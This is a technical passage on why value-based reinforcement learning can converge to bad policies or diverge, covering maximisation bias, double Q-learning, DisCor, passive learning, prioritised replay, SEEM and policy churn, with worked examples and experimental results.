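Learning can also end with a worse policy than it started with. Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The features could represent the optimal values exactly, and all three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal values, one converged to a worse policy, and one oscillated between two other policies.

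The transition probabilities and rewards that they publish are enough to calculate what each policy is worth:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Long-run behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.91 | converges (optimal policy) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | converges (trap) |
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | chatters with the policy below |
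| 1 | 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | chatters with the policy above |

So the run that oscillated was alternating between the two worst policies. Each policy produces data whose landmark lies in the other policy's region. In the trap, the landmark is at about (0.23, −0.59), where the estimate for taking action 1 in state 2 is −0.56. That action is worth 1.91 if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but the agent tries it in less than 2% of its data.

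Since ε is well below 1 − γ² = 0.19 here, *A* is positive definite in all four regions and the estimates cannot diverge. Monitoring the size of the weights would therefore not reveal any of these failures. More data would not fix them, because the analysis describes the average behaviour with unlimited data. Random fluctuations early in training determine which end state a run reaches. These fluctuations are large here because the replay buffer held only ten transitions, so these runs don't show how often larger systems fall into traps.

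In other problems, learning always ends at the same bad policy. In Gopalan and Thoppe's second example, with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, Q-learning converges from every starting point to weights whose greedy policy is the worst of the four. By the same kind of calculation, that policy is worth −4.36 from state 1 and −1.86 from state 2, while the best policy is worth −0.34 and 0.72. Young and Sutton had already reported similar results in 2020 for tasks that end and have no discounting. In their experiments, several methods that combine approximate values with greedy actions oscillated, had more than one fixed point, or converged reliably to the worst policy.

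Unlike the robot that settled for the stairwell, the agent in this second example keeps seeing evidence against its estimates. In state 1 it prefers action 2, but exploration makes it try action 1 in 5% of its visits. The TD error on those tries averages about +2.2, a sign that action 1 is better than the agent estimated. However, these transitions make up less than 4% of the data, and the weights that would have to change also determine the estimates for the rest. At the landmark the two influences cancel, so the evidence does not correct the estimates.

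### What the agent's own data contribute

Santos and colleagues studied the link between exploitation and the weights in an experiment on a four-state problem. As the agent exploits its estimates more, its data concentrate on the actions with the highest current estimates and the states those actions lead to. The weights then shift to fit those data. Because the states share weights, this can change which action looks best in other states, which changes the data again.

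Replacing the agent's choices with random ones in Gopalan and Thoppe's two problems gives mixed results, which suggests that this loop doesn't cause every poor end state in this section.

In the problem with several end states, training on random actions would make the optimal solution unstable. *A* then has a negative eigenvalue at the optimal weights, and a small error in one direction grows without bound, even though the greedy policy stays optimal. An agent that learns from its own nearly greedy actions converges to the optimal weights if it gets close enough to them. Letting the value estimate pick the actions therefore stabilises the optimal solution here, as the boundedness theorem would suggest.

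The loop also makes chattering possible in that problem. When the data distribution is fixed, the average Q-learning update changes continuously with the weights, because the maximum of two estimates doesn't jump when they cross. The updates on either side of the boundary between two neighbouring regions therefore can't push the weights in opposite directions at that boundary. The jump that holds the weights there comes only from a sudden change in the data.

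In the problem where learning always ends at the worst policy, letting the value estimate pick the actions makes little difference. Q-learning also has a stable solution there when actions are chosen at random, and the greedy policy for that solution is again the worst of the four. The bad result is therefore mainly due to features that generalise badly between the two states.

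## Does acting on an overestimate correct it?

Acting on an overestimate corrects it in the simplest setting, a bandit, which is a problem with one state and several actions, called arms. Each pull of an arm earns a random reward and does not affect later rewards. Suppose two arms both have an average reward of 10, and a greedy learner estimates each arm's value by averaging its past rewards. It pulls each arm once and gets 12 from arm A and 8 from arm B, so it keeps pulling A. If the next nine rewards average 10, A's estimate falls to (12 + 9 × 10)/10 = 10.2. That is still above 8, so the learner keeps pulling A, and B's estimate stays 2 too low.

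If the first rewards are 14 and 12 instead, two more pulls of A lower its estimate to about 11.3. The learner then switches to B and lowers that estimate too. Acting greedily corrects overestimates one after another, but an underestimate can last forever once another arm looks better.

### Why the averages come out too low

This asymmetry biases the averages downwards. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example small enough to list in full. Each of two arms pays 1 or 0. The learner pulls each arm once and then gives a third pull to the arm with the better result, or to arm 1 if they tie. When both arms pay 1 half the time, the four possible openings are equally likely:

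| First rewards (arm 1, arm 2) | Third pull | Expected average, arm 1 | Expected average, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | arm 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | arm 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | arm 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | arm 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mean of the four | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both arms are worth 0.5, but their averages fall short by 0.0625 in expectation. If arm 1 first returns 1, it always gets a second pull, which tends to lower its average. If it first returns 0, it gets a second pull only if arm 2 also returned 0.

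Nie and colleagues prove that, at any time fixed in advance, no arm's sample average exceeds its true mean in expectation if the sampling rule meets two conditions. A better record for an arm must never make the learner less likely to pull it, and an arm's record must not affect the choice among the other arms. Greedy and ε-greedy rules meet both conditions, as do upper-confidence-bound rules, which give a bonus to arms with few pulls. In simulations with three arms, the bias of the best arm soon vanished under an upper-confidence-bound rule but levelled off under the greedy rule, which can get stuck on an inferior arm.

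A learner can underestimate an arm on average without abandoning it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that samples a payoff with mean zero twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and only one more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks on average to 2/12, or about 0.17, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end below zero. The bias fades as samples accumulate, and it changes sign for a learner that samples more after bad results. Denrell also shows that careful Bayesian updating removes the bias on average, but most Bayesian learners still end up with an underestimate when payoffs and beliefs are normally distributed.

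A short formula covers all these cases. Let *N* be the number of pulls that an arm with true mean μ receives, and let $\hat\mu$ be its average reward. As long as the learner decides each pull from past results alone, the arm's rewards add up to μ𝔼[*N*] in expectation. Since their sum is also $\hat\mu N$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

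The average is too low whenever it is positively correlated with the number of pulls, and acting on an estimate creates that correlation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) prove this relationship in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, but warn against treating it as reassuring.

### Why the highest average comes out too high

The downward bias applies to an arm picked in advance. An analyst who picks the arm with the highest average, and then uses that average as the estimate of the arm's value, introduces an upward bias. Shin and colleagues show that the two biases oppose each other, so the net bias can be positive or negative.

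In the example with three pulls, each arm's average is 0.0625 too low in expectation. The higher of the two averages is still too high, with an expected value of 0.6875 when neither arm is worth more than 0.5. That expected value was 0.75 after the first two pulls. Giving the third pull to the arm with the higher estimate therefore removes a quarter of the overestimate, while giving it to a random arm would have removed none.

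Q-learning's targets also contain the highest of several estimates, which tends to be too high even if each one is correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big] \;\ge\; \max_b \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',b)\big]$$

This is the maximisation bias. If *m* actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average. That is 1/3 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. Noisy rewards have a similar effect. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that when Q-learning is run on a bandit with *k* arms and reward noise of standard deviation σ, the overestimate after *n* episodes is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$.

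Bootstrapping then passes the bias from state to state. Suppose every state has two equally good actions, with fresh errors of the kind just described. If the estimates are too high by *x* on average, the targets are too high by γ(*x* + 1/3). The two biases are equal when *x* = γ(*x* + 1/3). At γ = 0.99, this gives *x* = 33, about a hundred times the bias of a single maximum.

The errors don't have to be random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, take a state where all *m* actions have the same true value *V*, and let the errors in the estimates cancel exactly, with a mean square of *C*. Then

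$$\max_b Q(s,b) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

whether the errors come from noise, from a poor approximator or from values that haven't finished changing. They add that an overestimate does no harm to the policy if it is the same everywhere, since it leaves the ranking of actions intact. In practice it differs between states and actions, and bootstrapping spreads the wrong ranking.

### Separating the choice from the valuation

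The maximum is biased because the same errors decide which action looks best and how good it looks. In 2010 van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two tables, *Q*ᴬ and *Q*ᴮ, and using each new experience to update only one of them, picked at random. The target for *Q*ᴬ is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s',\, b^*\big), \qquad b^* = \arg\max_b Q^A(s',b)$$

and the target for *Q*ᴮ swaps the roles. An action may look best in *Q*ᴬ through luck, but *Q*ᴮ learned from other experiences and doesn't share that luck. With two arms worth 0.5 and one pull of each arm per table, the higher estimate in *Q*ᴬ is 0.75 on average, while the estimate in *Q*ᴮ for the same arm is 0.5.

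Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and noise makes *Q*ᴬ pick the worse one 20% of the time, the double estimate averages 0.8 instead of 1. Double Q-learning still converges to the optimal values when they are stored in a table and there is enough data for every action.

Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The player has 170 ways to bet a dollar, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and can also walk away, which earns nothing. With a step size that shrinks as 1/*n*, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updates to every action. A step size that shrinks more slowly reduced them to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

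In this experiment, the learner still overestimated every bet after trying each one 100,000 times. Its data included the losses, but each target also included the highest of 171 noisy estimates, which kept the estimates too high.

For deep networks, van Hasselt and colleagues made a smaller change called Double DQN. The current network picks the next action, and DQN's existing target network estimates that action's value. The two networks are not fully independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one. The researchers compared value estimates with the returns that trained agents earned on six Atari games. DQN's estimates were consistently too high, vastly so in some games, and its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values, and its learning was more stable. Ten years later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based*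 (2025) still described overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning algorithms for control.

### When trying an action does not correct its value

Even without the maximum's bias, the target depends on another estimate. Suppose that pressing a button usually ends the episode with no reward, but one time in a hundred leads to a room that is also worth 0 and that the learner values at 500. Without discounting, the targets for pressing the button average 5, although its true value is 0. A learner with a step size of 0.1 needs about 22 visits to the room to remove 90% of the error there, which takes about 2,200 presses. Until then, the learner keeps overestimating the button's value. A learner that used actual returns would get 0 after every press and would remove 90% of the button's error in about 22 presses.

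Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, studied this weakness and gave corrective feedback its name. Their starting point is a contextual bandit, in which the reward depends on the current state but the action doesn't affect the next one. A greedy learner there picks the actions it overrates, observes their true rewards and corrects precisely those errors. With bootstrapped targets, a visit supplies a true reward plus an estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, repeating the visit doesn't help. To track this they define the value error after round *k* as

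$$\mathrm{Err}_k = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi_k}}\big[\,|Q_k(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|\,\big]$$

where *Q*\* holds the optimal values and the average follows the states and actions that the current policy visits. If corrective feedback works, this number should fall steadily.

### A tree with neglected leaves

Their example is a binary tree of seven states: a root, two middle states and four leaves. At the root and the middle states, one action leads to the left child and the other to the right. Any action at a leaf earns a reward and ends the episode. Every episode passes through the root but only one of the four leaves, so each leaf receives fewer updates on average than the states above it. Yet only the leaves have targets that are actual rewards. The values of the middle states depend on the leaves, and the root's value depends on the middle states.

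With a separate table entry for each state and action, this would only delay learning. If every round fitted all transitions exactly, the leaves would be right after one round, the middle states after two and the root after three. In Kumar and colleagues' example, however, the states share parameters in two groups. The frequent updates near the root use wrong leaf values as targets, and because parameters are shared, they also introduce errors into values elsewhere that were already right. The estimates don't converge, but a few rounds are enough when training starts at the leaves and works upwards.

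They then looked for the same effect in small problems whose optimal values they could compute, using a network with two hidden layers to represent the learned values. The learner received every transition in the problem, weighted by the policy's visits, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. In each round they computed the cosine similarity between the policy's visits to each state and the increase in error there. It is positive when error tends to grow in the states the policy visits most, and negative when error tends to fall there. In a bandit with true targets, the similarity was negative until the learner converged at about round 25, and then fluctuated around zero. With bootstrapped targets, it was positive for long periods.

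That correlation comes from a few illustrative runs, and it doesn't establish that the visits raised the error, because a rising overestimate also attracts visits. In the other experiments, training on the current policy's data sometimes settled far from the optimal values, although the network could represent them. This happened less often with a replay buffer, but performance could collapse even after the policy had come close to optimal. Results were worse when rewards were sparse or noisy.

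### An exponential lower bound

Kumar and colleagues also state a theorem about larger trees, with *H* levels, about 2ᴴ states and a reward at a single leaf. Linear features can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. Even so, according to the theorem, Q-learning on the current policy's data or on a replay buffer needs a number of rounds of at least the order of

$$\gamma^{-H}$$

if it converges at all. Each round is an exact fit to the bootstrapped targets, with all transitions available, so the theorem counts rounds of fitting and not samples.

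The bound grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, but slowly when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a tree with 20 levels already has about a million states, but γ⁻ᴴ is only 1.2. The paper's larger example has 1,000 levels, for which a full tree would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a policy that gives every action at least a 1% chance. The bound is then about 10⁹ rounds.

The proof in the preprint also has a gap. To show that each round changes the weights very little, it needs an upper limit on the size of an inverse matrix, but dividing by the size of the matrix, as it does, gives a lower limit. The same step would apply to a table with one entry per state and action, where the conclusion is false. An exact fit to the table learns the reward in the first round and all the optimal values after *H* rounds, however rarely the policy visits the rewarding leaf. The theorem may still hold for some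 other features, but this argument doesn't establish it. The seven-state tree and the experiments better support the case for missing corrective feedback.

### Training first where the targets are right

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, DisCor (short for distribution correction), leaves the agent's actions alone and changes how much each stored transition counts. They derive the weighting that would reduce the value error most. It favours transitions that still have a large error relative to their targets, provided that the update would bring the estimate close to the optimal value. Since nobody knows the optimal values during training, they train a second network, Δ, to estimate how wrong each value is:

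$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow |Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma\,\Delta(s',b^*)$$

Here *y* is the bootstrapped target and *b*\* is the greedy next action. A transition then gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',b^*)}{\tau}\right)$$

where the temperature τ sets how sharply the weights differ. A move that ends the episode has no next estimate and keeps its full weight. With τ = 1 and γ close to 1, a move whose target is probably wrong by 3 gets about 5% of that weight. In the tree, this trains the leaves first and the root last. Prioritised replay, which favours large TD errors whether or not the target is any good, performed poorly in their robot tasks.

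DisCor gave the largest gains on hard problems. On a benchmark where one agent had to learn ten simulated robot tasks together, it raised the success rate of the standard algorithm SAC by half and made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC. On easier control problems that SAC already handled well, the benefit was small but consistent.

The method has two limits. Δ is learned by bootstrapping, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as *Q*. In the small problems, a version that used the true errors instead of Δ did better. Reweighting also can't supply transitions that the agent never collected.

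### Learning from another agent's data

If an agent's own data don't reliably correct its errors, another agent's data might work just as well. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in pairs. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

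In the tandem design, both agents are Double DQN learners with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Only the active agent plays the game during training. The passive agent trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only when the experimenters measure its score. Training lasts 200 million steps. The active agent learns from these data, so they are evidently good enough to learn from.

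Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent generally performed worse than the active agent across 57 Atari games, and found the same with other agents and simpler tasks. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, their greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

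Their explanation is extrapolation error, which arises when a network values actions that are rare in its data by generalising from more common ones. Suppose in some state action *a* is worth 10 and action *b* is worth 5, but the passive network values them at 10 and 11. The active agent prefers *a* and explores so little that *b* makes up only 0.5% of the data from this state. The error of 6 on *b* therefore adds just 0.18 to the average squared error, so training does little to remove it. But when the passive agent plays, it takes *b* almost every time. An active agent with the same wrong estimate would also take *b*, but its data would soon contain plenty of evidence that *b* is worth 5.

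Other results fit this account. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent explored more, and a larger replay buffer delayed the passive agent's decline. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so undertraining alone does not explain its poor performance. When it copied the active network's lower layers and trained only the final linear layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Training more of the network gave it more freedom to generalise differently from the active agent, even on the same data.

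### A good policy that cannot stay good

In the tandem design, the passive agent starts from different weights, so small early differences could grow. Ostrovski and colleagues ruled this out with a forked version. They trained one agent normally, copied it exactly, and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy trained on its games. The copy started with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy, but its score still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The score fell more slowly when the copy trained instead on a frozen replay buffer, which held data from many successive policies.

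They first gave the tandem's passive agent the same targets as the active one to find out what bootstrapping contributes. This removed the passive network's overestimates relative to the active network, but only slightly narrowed the gap in scores. They then removed bootstrapping altogether in the forked design by training the copy to predict the actual returns of the frozen policy, so the targets contained neither a maximum nor value estimates. The copy's predictions became accurate for the data it trained on, but its score still collapsed because the greedy policy relied on values of rare actions that the data barely constrained. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the overestimates but is not the root cause of the passive agent's failure.

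This failure therefore differs from Baird's counterexample, in which bootstrapping drives the estimates to infinity during training. Here the predictions can fit the training data well and stay bounded, but the agent can perform badly when it acts, because its choices lead it to states and actions that the data cover poorly. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". This conjecture goes well beyond their experiments, which use particular networks and mostly a few games. They note that earlier work succeeded with much larger fixed datasets, and suspect that dataset size explains the difference.

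### How much an agent's own data are worth

The last variant tests most directly how much self-selected data helps. Both agents played, and the passive one trained on a mixture of the two agents' experience. In the four games tested, the gap shrank greatly when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data was its own, and disappeared when half was. The greater variety of the mixed data could explain part of the gain, but variety alone did not prevent the decline in the forked experiments, even when the frozen buffer contained data from many policies.

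Ostrovski et al. find that an agent needs its own data. Their tandem experiments compare those data with another agent's, which rarely test the actions that the passive agent wrongly rates highest. Kumar et al. find that an agent's own data can still fail to correct it, but their DisCor experiments make a different comparison, either with the same data weighted better or with a problem in which the targets are true. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that acting on an overestimate produces useful evidence, and that a bootstrapping learner with shared parameters may use that evidence badly.

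The two papers differ more on bootstrapping, partly because they study different failures. Kumar and colleagues gave their learner every transition in the small problems, so it had some data on each action, and wrong targets were the main obstacle. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agent had little data on the actions it came to prefer, and correct targets for the other actions could not make up for that. An ordinary agent can face both problems at once. It tries the actions it overrates, which helps with missing data, but its targets may still be wrong.

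### Errors that self-play does not reach

Even with true targets, an agent corrects an overestimate only if its own behaviour leads to the situation where the estimate fails. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is an example. It learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't otherwise play Go well. Its best-known method is to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. Human experts learned the method and won with it unaided, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

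The bandit asymmetry suggests how such an error could survive millions of games of self-play. In a game with one winner, an overestimate for one side is an underestimate for the other. If KataGo rates the ring as safe, the copy of KataGo playing the other side rates attacking it as a waste of moves. The copy doesn't attack, so no game shows that the attack would have worked.

The attack's success doesn't prove that missing experience is the cause. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against such attacks, though this training should have cured it if missing experience were the whole problem. The network may also generalise badly from ordinary groups of stones to rings, and a limited number of new examples may not fix that. Bootstrapping is unlikely to be the cause, since KataGo learns to value positions mainly from the results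 of finished games.

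## How often do deep value networks diverge in practice?

DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often such networks become unstable. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, repeating each pairing of game and settings three times, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

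### Soft divergence on Atari

DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 100 in size. Van Hasselt and colleagues counted a run as soft divergence if its largest estimated action value passed that limit.

Value estimates passed 100 in many runs, but no run produced an invalid number, which was the test for unbounded divergence. Estimates frequently rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100, much like the two-state example with an extra parameter. The test is lenient and the runs were short by Atari standards, so the results don't show that every network would have recovered.

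The kind of target mattered a great deal. A Q-learning target needs a network to pick the next action and a network to value it, and each can be either the current network or the target network:

| Target | Picks the next action | Values that action | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
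| Double Q-learning | current network | target network | about 10% |
| Target Q-learning | target network | target network | also among the lowest |

Inverse double Q-learning separates choosing an action from estimating its value, but it still bootstraps from the network being trained. Its 33% divergence rate suggests that overestimation and moving targets each cause part of the instability. Using a target network helped considerably here, though it doesn't guarantee stability in theory.

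Bootstrapping less also made soft divergence less common. It occurred in 94% of the ordinary Q-learning runs with one-step targets, compared with 21% when the target contained ten steps of actual rewards. These multi-step targets used no importance ratios, which avoided the variance that ratios add but introduced some bias.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to be more stable because they can behave more like lookup tables. With ordinary Q-learning, however, soft divergence occurred in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% of runs with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every network size. The larger networks still achieved the best scores.

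Runs with unrealistic value estimates (soft divergence) generally scored worse, but some did reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the ranking of the actions was still roughly right. The best configuration even used ordinary Q-learning targets, the least stable kind, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

### When errors choose what to replay

Prioritised replay lets the estimate's own errors choose the training data. Its sampling probability *P*(*i*), which is essentially proportional to |δᵢ|^κ, combines with its correction weight to give transition *i* an average influence of

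$$P(i)\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta} \;\propto\; |\delta_i|^{\,\kappa(1-\beta)}$$

With β = 1, large errors get more frequent but smaller updates, so their total influence is the same as under uniform replay. With β = 0, prioritization has its full effect.

The two-state example shows how this can cause divergence. At γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0.98*w* in state 1 and −0.02*w* in state 2, a ratio of 49 to 1. Suppose the buffer holds 99 transitions from state 2 for each one from state 1. Uniform replay is then safe, because stability requires only 24.5 updates of state 2 for each update of state 1. Priorities computed from the current errors change that proportion:

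| Priority κ | Correction β | Effective updates of state 2 per update of state 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | any | 99 | converges |
| 1/2 | 0 | 14 | diverges |
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 31 | converges |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | diverges |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | converges |

Updates from state 2 limit the growth of *w*, but prioritised replay undersamples that state because its errors are small. It mostly samples state 1, where each update makes the next error larger.

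The Atari results were similar. Van Hasselt and colleagues varied the strength of prioritization, κ, from 0 to 2, and set the importance-sampling exponent, β, to 0.4 or to 0, which removes the correction. As κ increased, the share of runs with soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for ordinary Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Removing the correction raised the share by up to 10%. Scores were also lower when κ was 1 or 2.

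This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that prioritised replay improved DQN's scores, because that version ended training with the full correction, while these experiments never raised β above 0.4. Because the researchers set the priority themselves and compared it across many other settings, this is good evidence that selecting data by error can make a deep network less stable.

### Predicting divergence from gradients

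The Atari study counted unstable runs but didn't explain what distinguishes them. In 2023, Yue and colleagues used the idea of self-excitation to predict divergence in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a fixed data set. Their predictor compares how strongly an update moves the target with how strongly it moves the current estimate.

Let *x* be a recorded state and action, and let *x*\* be the next state with the action that looks best there. As before, the inner product of the network's gradients measures how far an update at one input affects another:

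$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta Q(x)^\top \nabla_\theta Q(x')$$

For a whole data set, collect these numbers in two matrices, *K*(*X*,*X*) for the recorded pairs and *K*(*X*\*,*X*) for the effect of the recorded pairs on their targets. If the best-looking actions stay the same, a small update with learning rate η changes the vector of TD errors *u* as follows:

$$u \leftarrow (I + \eta M)\,u, \qquad M = \gamma K(X^*,X) - K(X,X)$$

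If *M* has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows with each update. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. For a single transition, *M* is γ*k*(*x*\*,*x*) − *k*(*x*,*x*). In the two-state example, with features 1 and 2, this equals 2γ − 1, the growth rate we calculated directly earlier.

In a neural network, *M* changes during training. Yue and colleagues observed that in their tasks the gradients eventually settled into a steady pattern and the actions with the highest estimated values stopped changing. After that point, they could predict what would happen. When they varied the discount factor on simulated robot tasks, a positive SEEM reliably identified the runs whose estimates would exceed a million.

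For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the inverse of the estimates falls linearly and reaches zero after a finite number of updates, at which point the estimates become infinite. A line fitted to updates 450 to 500 predicted a breakdown at update 605, which is when it happened. With Adam, a more common optimiser, the theory predicts that the estimates grow polynomially instead. In the experiments, the growth was cubic for a three-layer network.

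The analysis leaves out target networks and does not explain why the gradients settle. It also does not extend to agents that collect data as they learn, because new transitions disturb the steady pattern. SEEM therefore predicts divergence from bootstrapped targets when the value estimate does not choose the data.

### Why layer normalisation helps

The same gradients show why ordinary networks are prone to self-excitation. A network with the common ReLU activation becomes almost linear when its inputs are large, so an update can have its greatest effect far from the data. In one test, an update that changed the prediction at input (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

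Robot tasks make divergence worse because their actions are continuous, such as the torque on each joint. When estimates diverged, the action with the highest estimated value tended to move to the edge of the permitted range. Raising the estimate for a moderate recorded action then raises the estimate for an extreme action even more, and the training target uses the extreme action's estimate.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the signals in a layer and divides by their standard deviation:

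$$h_j \leftarrow \frac{h_j - \operatorname{mean}(h)}{\operatorname{sd}(h)}$$

Layer normalisation turns the signals (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about the same signal, (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so a distant input can no longer produce a proportionally larger one. In the two-dimensional test with layer normalisation, an update had its largest effect at the updated point and less effect further away. An update is therefore more likely to move the estimate being updated more than that estimate's target.

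Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with other methods on a simulated walking task, using SEEM, their measure for predicting whether value estimates will diverge. Layer normalisation and weight normalisation both kept SEEM down, while weight decay and dropout had little effect. Batch normalisation worked well at first, but SEEM later rose and the value estimates swung widely.

Layer normalisation helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual transitions, it raised the total score of the offline algorithm CQL over nine tasks from 50 to 300. With the full data sets, the scores hardly changed. Yue and colleagues also tried SAC on two tasks where the agent collected its own data. Without the slowly updated target network, SAC scored almost nothing, but with layer normalisation added it did as well as the standard version. Two tasks are too few to show that target networks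 are generally unnecessary.

### Policy churn

Even when the estimates remain bounded, the actions they favour can change quickly. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that one update of a DQN-style agent typically changes the greedy action in about 10% of states. Over ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners had been that a 10% change would take 1,000 updates.

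Much of this churn doesn't improve the policy. On Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's play was arguably optimal. This is possible because in many states several actions are equally good or have no effect.

Churn remained high when Schaul and colleagues trained a good agent on a fixed data distribution, so it does not require the feedback loop through the agent's data. It also remained high when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. Churn dropped sharply only when they froze the deeper layers and trained a linear approximator. They attribute churn to noisy updates to a deep network, which affect every state and action at once. This mechanism differs from the chattering in Gordon's example, where a limited approximator fitted to one policy's data gives value estimates that favor a different policy.

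Churn can help an agent explore. Schaul and colleagues removed an agent's random actions after an early phase of training by setting ε to 0, and it still learned well on many Atari games. In another variant, they kept the random actions but let the target network choose the rest, so the agent's behaviour changed only once every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered performance. Removing both kinds of exploration made performance collapse in most games.

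The agent produces far more churn than it needs. Choosing actions with a copy of the network up to about 1,000 updates old still gave most of the benefit. Advantage Learning, which widens the gaps between action values, reduced churn substantially, but agents trained with it still learned without random actions.

The evidence that churn causes harm is less direct. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it partly explains why a good agent can deteriorate when it trains on data it didn't collect. Churn therefore seems useful, or at least tolerable, as long as the agent can try the actions it newly prefers, and risky otherwise.

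### Larger networks and more updates

The Atari study used small networks and made one update for every four actions. Current agents often make several updates per action to learn more from each piece of experience. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 612 runs under much harsher conditions. Most used SAC, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. The critics had 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation.

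A rule stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 10⁸, whose average value exceeded 10⁶ in magnitude, or whose numbers became invalid. With four updates per action and a limit of 80,000 steps, it stopped 31 of 64 runs on the walking task Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant, where the agent controls a four-legged body. It stopped none of 40 runs on three other tasks. The stopped runs ended too early to prove that their estimates would have grown forever. But the count of diverging runs may be too low, because estimates were still rising at the end of 30 of the other 33 Walker2d runs.

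With 16 updates per action on Walker2d, the rule stopped all ten runs with the large networks but none of the 24 runs with the standard 256 units per layer, which lasted 40,000 steps. The large networks also trained on larger batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

Letting these agents choose their own actions did not reliably keep their value estimates under control. This may be because an agent that makes many updates per action can amplify an error before it collects the evidence to correct it. More frequent updates made the estimates grow faster on Walker2d and Ant, but slower on Humanoid.

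Bu and colleagues could often tell early which runs were at risk of diverging. They measured how fast the logarithm of the average value grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. In pairs of runs, the one with faster growth was stopped first 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with 50% for guessing. When this growth was measured, the estimates in runs that were later stopped were typically still more than a hundred times below the stopping threshold. The share of inactive units, another common warning sign, did not predict which runs would be stopped. Early growth also failed as a predictor for TD3, a related algorithm.

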